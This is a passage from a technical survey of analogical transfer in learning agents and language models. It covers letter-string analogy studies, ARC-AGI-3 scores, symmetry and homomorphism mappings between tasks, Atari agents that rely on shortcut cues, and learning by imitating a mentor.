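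To track this process during training, Minegishi and colleagues summed the squared distances between counterparts, which they call the *Dirichlet energy*. In the example, each pair contributes 2. The energy fell substantially before the network began to name unseen counterparts. Attention from f to the entity before it, which is how a transformer copies information between positions, also tended to rise before the answers improved. The direction of f came to align with the direction from entity to counterpart at about the same time as the answers improved. This last measure is needed because a low energy shows only that counterparts are close together, and the direction from entity to counterpart could still differ between pairs.

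Older work on word embeddings found similar shifts. For example, the shift from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen". The new finding is that a network can build such a shift between two sets from their relations alone. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. A stronger test would change the embeddings inside a trained network and check whether its answers change as predicted.

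### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues then gave a small puzzle of the same kind to Gemma 2, a family of language models Google released in 2024. In one set of entities, relation a leads from 1 to 2 and relation b leads from 1 to 3. In the other set, a leads from 6 to 4 and b leads from 6 to 7. Given that 1 corresponds to 6, the model must find what corresponds to 3. The answer is 7, because b leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7.

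The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave 7 a probability of 74%. As the representations of corresponding entities moved closer together in the later layers, the probability of the right answer rose. The alignment that took many training steps in the small network happened here from layer to layer in a single forward pass. With more entities, the right answer emerged in later layers. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on E-KAR, a set of 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

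The smaller model's success depended on how the puzzle was written. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the entities, the probability of the right answer fell to 9%. When they wrote the puzzle in the notation of their own small task, the model preferred 6 (41%) to 7 (27%). Either change would hardly affect a person who had understood the puzzle. The researchers also avoided numbering the sets 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, since a model could then answer correctly by adding three.

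### From entities to actions

These puzzles contain no actions, but an action could take the place of an entity if the training facts described it by its relations, for example that taking the key enables unlocking the door. A network might then represent "take key" and "fetch plank" at matching points and map one to the other with the same shift it uses for any other pair. Minegishi and colleagues didn't test this, and there are reasons for caution.

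Their two sets use identical relation labels, so someone had already described both in one vocabulary. In Breakout and Pong the relations differ, and DORA had to match "right-of" with "above" as well as "right" with "up". A single added vector also gives an entity the same counterpart every time. In the grid that Ravindran and Barto folded along its diagonal, "north" had one counterpart in cell A and another in cell B, so the vector would have to depend on the state. A larger transformer could perhaps learn such a vector, since it can combine several symbols before adding it.

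The symbol f also marked the correspondences for the small network. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version without f, in which the network saw matching groups of entities side by side and had to complete the second group. It still learned to do so, but less accurately. Even in this version, the network had seen both sets of entities during training, whereas DORA had no training on Pong. The result is therefore a weak counterexample to Doumas and colleagues' claim that transfer needs explicit role binding.

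### The dispute over letter strings

ASPECT relied on a language model to decide which object in a new task corresponds to which object in the old one, so it matters in practice whether such models match things by their roles or by their resemblance to familiar text. Psychologists and computer scientists argued over this from 2023 to 2025, mostly using letter-string puzzles. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the dispute no longer bears on what current systems can do, but the tests they designed are still useful.

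In a typical puzzle, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the solver has to change "i j k" in the same way. Most people answer "i j l", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter, one of the critics of SME's hand-made descriptions, devised puzzles of this kind, and he and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program to solve them.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on such puzzles and three other kinds of analogy problem. They reported that the model matched or surpassed people in most settings without any examples to learn from.

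GPT-3 may have solved these puzzles from memory, since its training data contained the alphabet, and probably similar puzzles, many times. Lewis and Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, if the new alphabet begins b, x, q, d, m, and "b x q" changes to "b x d", then "x q d" should change to "x q m". The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but the answer can't come from memory. People still did well on the altered puzzles, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. Hodel and West reported a similar failure of GPT-3 on simple variations.

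Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting, which language models were known to do badly. To find the letter after d in an unfamiliar order, a model has to keep track of positions in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. This answers the objection for GPT-4 with code. But people solved the puzzles without a computer, and a model that can't apply the "next letter" relation to a new list by itself has a limitation, whether or not it is a failure of analogy.

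Lewis and Mitchell later tested three of the four original kinds of problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), with more mixed results. The models did clearly worse than people on simple letter strings, but the gap shrank on harder ones because people also did badly. On grids of digits, only one of two alterations lowered the models' performance more than people's. On questions about stories, the order of the answers affected the models but not people.

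### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues asked people and language models to map the relations between ordinary words onto sequences of letters and symbols, a task less likely to appear in training text. The best models matched people in several conditions, but models and people reacted differently to some changes in the task and to misleading words.

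Much broader evidence against the memory explanation comes from ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles designed to be new to the solver. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, in which several agents write programs for the change, test them, and pass their solutions to a step that revises them. This is close to the use of code that Webb and colleagues defended. Such systems now ordinarily use code to reason, so the question of what a model could do without it is less interesting.

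These puzzles still give the source and the target in the same form. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between different kinds of problem, using six sets of logic and mathematics questions. They put worked examples from one set into the prompt and asked the model a question from another. The table shows how three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 did on logical deduction puzzles when the examples were proofs from a set called ProofWriter.

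| Model size (parameters) | No examples | Examples chosen by shared words | Examples chosen by similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 61% | 41% | 61% |
| 12 billion | 73% | 67% | 78% |
| 27 billion | 78% | 87% | 90% |

Examples that only shared words with the question greatly worsened the smallest model's performance and somewhat worsened the middle one's, a clear case of negative transfer. They improved the largest model's performance. Liu and colleagues think surface differences between the examples and the question distract small models, while larger models use the reasoning that the two have in common. The largest Gemma model still did worse with examples than without them in five of the pairings of question sets.

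The gains may have less to do with analogy than this suggests. School mathematics problems improved the largest model's logical deduction by 7 to 12 percentage points, about as much as the proofs did. A word problem about money has little structure in common with a logic puzzle, except that both are solved step by step. So the model may have learned from the examples to write out its steps carefully, without matching parts of one problem to parts of the other.

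### Learning new controls from the context

An agent in a new environment has to find out what its actions do, and some researchers train transformers to do this without further changes to their weights. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the whole learning histories of reinforcement learning agents as they went from unskilled to skilled, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. On a new task of a similar kind, the transformer improved from episode to episode as its own attempts filled its context, the recent text or events it can take into account.

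Such a network has one output for each action it was trained with, so it can fail if the set of actions changes or the same outputs come to mean different things. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues removed this restriction in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2024). Their network outputs a vector, and the agent takes the available action whose own vector is most similar. During training, the researchers kept replacing the actions' vectors with new random ones, so the network couldn't learn that a certain vector means "left" and had to infer what each action did from the results of taking it. After training, it handled sets of actions it hadn't been trained on, including larger ones, in simple choice problems and a small grid world. In some configurations it did better than networks trained for one particular set of actions.

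The network transfers a way of exploring. It has learned to try actions and repeat the ones that lead to reward, and it does this afresh for each set of actions. DORA instead matched a new action with an old one and applied an old rule to it. The two kinds of transfer are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent does well with controls it has never used.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

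The best-known test of learning controls from scratch is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, which may have names like ACTION3 (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do, or how to win.

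The score depends on how many actions an agent needs to finish each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent that finishes every level in no more actions than the median scores 100%.

The first language models tested scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why, using 160 recorded games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote down their reasoning. The most common problem, in the terms used for the museum chair, was that the models knew an action's physical effect but not its role. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it to reproduce a pattern. By the sixth step, Opus had found the action that turned the bucket and the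 action that poured paint, but it never combined them.

The second problem was false analogy. The models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for known ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout, even though nothing in the games' controls resembled those of Breakout. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, and scored zero. According to ARC Prize, a slight visual resemblance led the model to a whole theory of the game, and it then wasted its actions testing the wrong things. Brian Ross's students made the same mistake when a familiar story led them to the wrong principle of probability.

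Success could also mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character, a mistake that happened not to prevent it from winning. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept applying its mistaken rule and never recovered. An agent that transfers a policy from one level to the next needs to know why the policy worked, since a wrong explanation may fit the first task perfectly.

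These diagnoses rely on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, and GPT-5.5 wrote its account in a special mode that prompted it for explanations. These accounts may leave out what determined a move, but the recorded moves are consistent with them.

### How the scores rose

The games are hard partly because an agent has to remember what it has tried. Under the foundation's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the other set-up, the *provider adapter*, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game with the bucket once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

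| Model | When | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows come from Faisal's account of the 2026 results, and dashes mark scores missing from the table's sources. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and on average 52% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency for longer.

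Other systems reach similar scores on the public games by having the model write its ideas as a program. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the model first decides what the objects are, then writes code that predicts what each action will do to them. It checks the code against everything that has happened so far and plans its moves by simulating them in the code. This scored 99% with two Claude models, although the researchers used a stronger model to replay the games that went badly and kept the better result. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is stricter and makes no move in the game until the proposed rule reproduces the whole recorded history. MASTER tested its candidate mappings on recorded experience in much the same way, but these agents test rules about the current game and use no source task.

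Frieder's system does the same with far fewer resources, running an open model without internet access on a single graphics processor. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then records it as confirmed or ruled out. It had no training in how to explore, and it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The winning team scored 72.56% in the final results.

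### Known roles and new controls

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that an agent can quickly learn what unfamiliar controls do, but not how much it relies on analogy to do so. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during play give some idea. In one game, it wrote a list pairing operations with places on the screen, such as "rotate" with the coordinates of the spot to click. The idea of rotation came from the model's earlier training, along with whatever it knows about rotated shapes, but it had to learn from the game where to click to rotate something. With this list, the model can plan in terms of operations and look up the control for each.

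In another game, where Astra could run code, it began by writing a program to solve mazes, then added others for fighting and for patrolling guards as it met them. It was reusing its knowledge of a whole kind of problem, much as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook a different game for Breakout. Astra also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen, so a wrong analogy would soon have led to a wrong prediction that it could detect.

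Separating the two kinds of learning would take pairs of games. An agent would play one game, then a second with either the same rules but different pictures and controls, or different rules. If it saved more actions when the rules stayed the same, the extra saving would measure how much it gained from matching roles. Franklin and Frank used a similar design with people, keeping or switching the goals that went with each set of keys. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, and although a game's later levels build on the earlier ones, the controls stay the same.

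The games are also deterministic, as ARC Prize points out, so an agent needs far fewer trials to learn the controls. One press shows what an action does in a given position. In a shaft where "up" works only two times in ten, the first press would usually leave the agent where it was, and an agent that relied on one trial would then conclude that "up" does nothing.

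## When several correspondences fit equally well

An agent can have complete records of two tasks and still not know which actions correspond. In the corridor and the shaft without goals, "right" could be paired with either "up" or "down" without producing errors. More records would not help, because both pairings fit every step the agent could take.

### Why structure alone leaves a choice

Suppose h is a mapping from source to target that preserves all rewards and transition probabilities, with h(s) and h(a) as the counterparts of state s and action a. Let σ be an automorphism of the target, such as a mirror image. Write R and P for the source's rewards and probabilities, and R′ and P′ for the target's. Then

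R′(σ(h(s)), σ(h(a))) = R′(h(s), h(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(σ(h(s)), σ(h(a)), σ(h(t))) = P′(h(s), h(a), h(t)) = P(s, a, t)

In each line, the left-hand equality holds because σ preserves the target's structure, and the right-hand one holds because h preserves the source's. So h followed by σ is as good a mapping as h. Conversely, if h and k are one-to-one and both preserve everything, then the inverse of h followed by k is an automorphism of the target, so k is h followed by an automorphism. Therefore, if two tasks have any perfect one-to-one mapping between them, they have exactly as many as the target has automorphisms.

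In two empty five-by-five grids, an agent can move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A mapping between the grids must give each move the same counterpart in every cell. The south-west corner of the source can correspond to any of the four corners of the target. Two moves lead out of that target corner, and either can be the counterpart of "north". These two choices determine the rest of the mapping, because "east" must correspond to the other move, the counterpart of "south" must undo the counterpart of "north", and every source cell is some number of steps north and east of the south-west corner. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings, which are the rotations and reflections of a square.

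If the actions didn't have to be relabelled the same way in every state, there would be 128 mappings. In each corner, two moves run into walls and have the same effect, so their counterparts could be swapped in that corner alone. Each corner therefore doubles the count, but the extra mappings make no practical difference.

A goal reduces the number of correspondences that fit equally well, because the goal of one grid must correspond to the goal of the other. The table assumes that the goal is in the same cell of both grids. The axes of symmetry are the middle row, the middle column and the two diagonals.

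| Position of the goal | Cells of this kind | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| no goal | – | 8 |
| centre | 1 | 8 |
| a corner, or elsewhere on an axis | 16 | 2 |
| off every axis | 8 | 1 |

If the goal is in the centre of one grid and in a corner of the other, no mapping works.

### When the choice doesn't matter

Each mapping in the table is a homomorphism, so by Ravindran's proof each one turns an optimal policy into an optimal policy. Suppose the goal is in the north-east corner and the agent has learned to go north to the wall and then east. One mapping leaves this policy unchanged, and the other, a reflection across the diagonal, changes it to going east to the wall and then north. Both routes take eight moves from the south-west corner.

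The agent could even switch between the two mappings at every step, because each move would still be optimal. This is safe only if the source policy is optimal. Suppose an imperfect policy goes north from a cell on the diagonal and wastes a move by going west from the cell just east of it. The reflected policy goes east from the diagonal cell and south from the cell just north of it. An agent that alternated between the two policies could step north and then south forever, although either policy alone would reach the goal.

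Symmetry can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. When a pole on a cart tips to the right, the pushes that balance it are the mirror image of those for a pole tipping to the left. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) built such symmetries into neural networks in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, so that what a network learned in one situation immediately applied to its mirror image. Their networks learned faster than ordinary ones on the pole-balancing task, a grid world and Pong.

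### Half of one mapping and half of another

A player matching Breakout to Pong faces a similar choice. If both screens were square, there would be eight ways to lay one on the other, but only two would put the edge with the Breakout paddle on the edge with the Pong paddle. One matches the right side of the Breakout screen to the top of the Pong screen, and the other matches it to the bottom. In Breakout, the player should move right if the ball is to the right of the paddle. The table shows all four possible translations of this rule.

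| "right-of" becomes | "right" becomes | Rule for Pong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | up | ball above: move up | paddle approaches the ball |
| below | down | ball below: move down | paddle approaches the ball |
| above | down | ball above: move down | paddle moves away |
| below | up | ball below: move up | paddle moves away |

The two consistent translations give the same way of playing. Each also translates the leftward rule, so a player ends up with both "if the ball is above, move up" and "if the ball is below, move down", whichever rule they start from. Neither inconsistent translation works. With the paddle at height 10 and the ball at height 14, a player using a consistent translation closes the gap in four moves, while a player using an inconsistent one widens it by one with each move until the paddle reaches the edge of the screen.

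This mistake is easy to make because each half is correct in some good mapping. Someone who checked only the pairing of relations, or only the pairing of actions, would find nothing wrong, so an agent that learns the two separately is at risk. DORA avoids the problem because it uses the same pairing of directions for the paddle's move and the ball's position, as *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* describes. If the pairing were reversed, both halves would change together. SME also avoids the mistake within a single mapping, because it merges only mutually consistent matches.

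### A hazard nobody described

Two mappings are equally good only if the tasks themselves are symmetric, not just their descriptions. Suppose that both grids have the goal in the north-east corner and a pit in the south-east corner, but the descriptions leave out the pit. In the source, the agent has learned to go north and then east, which avoids the pit. Two mappings fit the descriptions equally well, but the reflected one sends the agent east and then north, into the pit.

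If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, entering the pit gives a reward of −1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the safe route has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The reflected route reaches the pit on the fourth move, so its return is −0.9³, or about −0.73. Including the pit in the description would have left only one mapping, because the reflection puts the pit in the north-west corner.

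The same caution applies to a robot's body. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a robot that throws a ball well with its left hand. The mirrored throw is guaranteed to be optimal for the right hand only if the robot's situations have mirror images. A worn motor in one arm would break the guarantee.

An agent can search its own description of the task for symmetries, although this may take a lot of work. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) cites a 2008 proof by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran that finding the exact symmetries of an MDP is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Kuhlmann and Stone compared the rules of games in this way. The search can't reveal a feature that the description omits, such as a pit.

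### Ambiguity in working programs

Similarly, the program that Hinrichs and Forbus built paired the armour in one version of Micro-Rogue with the weapon in another. Those games had no actions for wielding a weapon or putting on armour, so swapping the two left the structure of the description unchanged, and nothing in it favoured the right pairing, even though armour and weapons are meant to play different roles in the game.

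Exchanging the weapon and the armour usually caused no trouble in play, probably because the plan for winning requires the hero to collect both before dealing with the snake. The hero still collected both, but in a different order. If the plan had required only the weapon, the hero would have collected the armour instead and gone to fight without a weapon.

Image translation with plain cycle-consistency has many more symmetries, usually infinitely many, because an automorphism only has to rearrange the images so that each kind stays as common as before. It doesn't have to preserve relations or the effects of actions. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved both halves of the symmetry argument for this case in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*.

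In one experiment, a network was trained to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The natural solution was to leave every digit unchanged, but the network learned to exchange some of them, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. In a second experiment, a network translated between two kinds of medical scan, and each result was compared with its left-right mirror image. On the test scans, the loss was only slightly lower for the results (0.83) than for the mirror images (1.01). But the mirror images were much worse translations, scoring 15.4 decibels against 23.8 for the results on a standard measure of how closely a picture matches the true one.

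Adding a penalty for changing the picture separated the two losses (0.46 and 2.31) but hardly improved the translations. Such a penalty requires source and target to have the same form, so it would be meaningless for a translator that turns camera pictures into joint angles.

Rewards can help choose between correspondences that fit the effects of actions equally well. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* introduces a transfer method that learns from the target's rewards, and an appendix gives an example on a three-by-three grid. The agent can only go up or right. It starts in the bottom left corner, gets 0.5 the first time it reaches a treasure in the top left corner, and gets 1 at the exit in the top right. (The text swaps the positions of the treasure and the exit, but the routes it describes fit only this arrangement.) The target has the same layout,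 but its positions are written in binary.

In both grids the best route is up, up, right, right, which passes the treasure. The route up, right, up, right misses it. The researchers paired the target's best route with each of these source routes. Both pairings got a perfect dynamics cycle-consistency score of 0, so the score can't be used to tell which pairing is better.

The alternative loss compares the source's value at each step with the reward that step earns in the target plus the discounted source value of the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good pairing scores 0 and the bad one scores about 1, the sum of two errors. On the second step, the target gives a reward of 0.5 for the treasure, but the source route has no treasure there, so the values differ by 0.5. On the first step, the source's value is about 1.47 because the treasure is still within reach, while continuing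 along the paired route is worth only 0.97, a difference of about 0.5.

The bad pairing also matches "up" with "up" on the first step and with "right" on the second. A rule that each action must keep the same counterpart throughout would have excluded this pairing without using rewards. Rewards are needed when the wrong mapping is a true symmetry of the moves. For example, on the larger grid with an exit in the north-east corner, a treasure in the north-west corner rules out the reflection, which the moves alone cannot do.

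### Settling the choice by trying

Experience can rule out a mapping only where its predictions differ from those of the other mappings. On an empty grid, the eight complete mappings agree about every step, so experience can't rule any of them out. This changes once the agent has fixed part of the mapping. Suppose it sees the target grid on a screen and has paired the cells, but the buttons are labelled A to D. It knows that A and C undo each other, as do B and D, which leaves eight ways to pair the buttons with the four moves.

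In the middle of the grid, the agent presses A and goes north. Two pairings remain, and pressing B decides between them. Pressing C would not help, because C is "south" in both. The agent can learn less from a test in a corner, because a button that does nothing there might stand for either of two moves. In Pong, once the player has paired "right-of" with "above", one button press is enough to distinguish "up" from "down".

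If moves sometimes fail, a single press is weak evidence, but the agent can keep a probability for each candidate pairing. After every step, it multiplies each pairing's probability by the chance of that step under that pairing, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. All eight pairings start at 0.125. When A takes the agent north, the two pairings in which A means "north" rise to 0.35 each, and the other six fall to 0.05 each. When B then takes it east, the correct pairing rises to 0.72. If the agent presses each button again with the same results, the correct pairing rises to 0.96, and after a third round it reaches 0.99.

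*Relativized Options* (Ravindran and Barto, 2003) used this method in the building with five similar rooms. The agent had one policy for collecting an object and leaving a room, and eight candidate transformations, the rotations and reflections. Only one transformation was right in each room. For example, "east" in the learned policy had to become "west" in one room and "north" in another. The agent kept separate probabilities for each room. At each step, it acted on the most probable transformation and then updated the probabilities of all eight.

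In the room that needed a quarter turn, the agent soon discarded every pure reflection, and its probability for the correct rotation reached 1.0 by the tenth update. The researchers averaged 100 runs at each of several rates of failed moves, with up to 70% of moves going the wrong way. The agent did not learn significantly more slowly than one that knew the right transformations from the start. An agent without the ready-made policy began to improve only after 30,000 trials. Ravindran and Barto point out that a wrong first guess did little harm because nothing in the building was catastrophic. If there were a pit in one corner, an agent acting on its best guess might fall in before it found the right transformation.

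They also tried a harder game, in which several robots wander about each room and one of them, the delayer, may chase the agent and hold it in place. The agent had to work out both the room's orientation and which robot was the delayer, which gave 40 candidates. Because none of the rooms exactly matched the one it had learned, even the best candidate could give a probability of zero to something that had just happened. The candidate's own probability would then fall to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The researchers therefore treated every probability below 0.01 as 0.01.

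With this change, the agent improved much faster at first than one that learned a separate policy for each room, but the separate policies did better in the end. Keeping the old policy fixed worked very badly, so the agent kept adjusting it while choosing among the candidates. In a typical run in one room, the agent was consistently choosing the correct candidate by 600 updates, and that candidate's weight came close to 1 after about 1,000.

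Another room had no delayer. The weights rose and fell, and different runs ended with different candidates. Whichever robot the agent took for the delayer, it could still complete the task as long as it had the orientation right.

The method chooses the best candidate from a list but does not indicate when every candidate is bad. For rooms where the old policy keeps failing, Ravindran and Barto suggest, but did not test, having the agent learn a separate copy of the policy from scratch, so that what it learns there doesn't spoil the original.

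## When the tasks share only part of their structure

In the building with five rooms, one of the eight transformations was always the right one. Often, though, the new task matches the old one in only some places, so no transformation fits everywhere. When an agent first arrives, it doesn't know which places match.

### Four ways a plausible match can mislead

The target task may have no counterpart for an action. In Price and Boutilier's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003), a learner that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west watched an expert that could move north, south, east and west. The learner's closest match for "east" is "north-east", which also moves it up one row of the grid each time.

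An action's counterpart in the new task may have an extra effect or precondition. Suppose the agent that learned to take a key, unlock the door and walk through is now in a hotel room, where the door locks itself. Walking through still gets the agent out, but the door also locks behind it, so if it left the key on the bed, it can't get back in. If the lock needs a code as well as a key, unlocking has an extra precondition, and turning the key alone does nothing.

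Two tasks can have different rewards even when every action has the same effect in both. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* describes a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, that has learned to run forwards and is now rewarded for running backwards. Each command still moves the same joint in the same way, so a method that compares only effects will pair every command with itself. The old policy then makes the Ant run the wrong way, much as practice at Giveaway hurt the Keepaway players.

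Finally, the old policy may have relied on a relation that held throughout the source task but doesn't hold in the target task. This failure is hard to spot in advance, because the policy can be excellent in the source task and every action can keep its meaning in the target task. The best-documented cases involve Atari agents.

### Playing Pong without watching the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen and computes relations between them, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely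 ignored the ball.

The rule works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded positions every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. As long as the opponent follows the ball, "if the opponent's paddle is above mine, move up" is nearly as good as "if the ball is above my paddle, move up".

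The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Their own agents and ordinary deep networks, which had been winning by 16 or 17 points on average, now played at the level of a random player, who loses by about 21. The usual way of inspecting a deep network, mapping the important parts of the picture, had not revealed this weakness because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

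Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving the opponent out of the list of objects. An agent trained this way won the normal game by 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported signs of the same habit in a homemade version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached the winning score of 21 after about 6,000 training iterations. But they did no better than random against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached.

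Look-alike objects misled the children with the cross-mapped stories, but the fault here was in the condition of the agents' rule. Every object kept its role, and "up" still meant "up". An accurate mapping would carry the fault into the next task. An agent that took this rule from Pong to Breakout would have nothing to follow, because Breakout has no opponent.

### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested how common such failures are. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, it freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moves towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

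They ran six kinds of deep network on altered versions of 17 games without further training. The networks had trained on the original games, usually for 200 million frames. The table shows three of the six. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, excluding the best and worst quarters.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
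| Freeway: all the cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a road. DQN never managed this when the cars were stopped. IMPALA held up best overall, and its average score on the altered games stayed above an expert human's. Blüml and colleagues can only guess why IMPALA did better.

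The Kangaroo result probably has a different cause from the Pong one. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. These agents learned the game's rewards well, but the altered game has no monkeys, so they can no longer earn the points they were collecting.

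For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played one altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, including all five in the table. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze, though by less than any deep network's score did. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other networks did worse.

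The comparison favours people in some ways. Blüml and colleagues chose changes that they expected people to cope with and that hurt most of the agents. People also kept learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The study shows that the agents' rules depended on incidental features of the original games, but it provides little evidence about how quickly an agent could recover if allowed to learn.

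Giving agents objects instead of pixels helped only partly. These agents were insensitive to colour changes, and the ones with decision trees lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still hurt object-based agents, as an agent can have the right objects and still rely on the wrong relation between them.

### Learning from a mentor with different abilities

To recover from a failed correspondence, an agent has to notice the failure and find out whether any part of the correspondence is still useful. Price and Boutilier worked out a way to do this for an agent that learns by watching an expert, the mentor. In their method, *implicit imitation*, the learner sees which states the mentor passes through but not which actions it takes. Price and Boutilier assume that the learner already knows which of its own states corresponds to each of the mentor's. The learner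 also knows its own rewards, so it can still learn which moves are possible from a mentor with a different goal.

The learner records how often the mentor goes from state s to state t, which gives an estimate Pₘ(s, t). It then computes the value of each state as

V(s) = R(s) + γ × the larger of A and B

A = the highest value of Σ P(s, a, t) V(t) over the learner's own actions a

B = Σ Pₘ(s, t) V(t)

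The sums run over all possible next states t. B counts the mentor's move as available to the learner before the learner has found an action that produces it. High values therefore spread back from the goal along the mentor's path and lead the learner to follow it.

This calculation assumes that the learner can reproduce the mentor's move. If it can't, the value of the state where the mentor made that move stays too high, and the learner keeps returning there even though it can't go on. Price and Boutilier call this "lock-up".

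A *feasibility test* prevents this. The learner compares each of its own actions with the mentor's move, one next state at a time. It divides the difference between the two estimated probabilities by their pooled standard deviation. If the result is above a threshold for any next state, the action counts as different from the mentor's move. (With r possible next states there are r chances of a false alarm, so each comparison gets 1/r of the permitted error rate.) The learner calls the mentor's move infeasible only if all its own actions differ from it, and from then on it leaves B out of the calculation for that state.

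Suppose the mentor goes east from a certain cell and reaches the next cell 95% of the time. The learner's four actions almost never take it there, so all four differ from the mentor's action. The learner keeps assuming that the move is possible until it has tried its actions often enough to be sure it isn't. The resulting inflated value helps by bringing the learner back to collect the missing evidence.

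### Building a bridge

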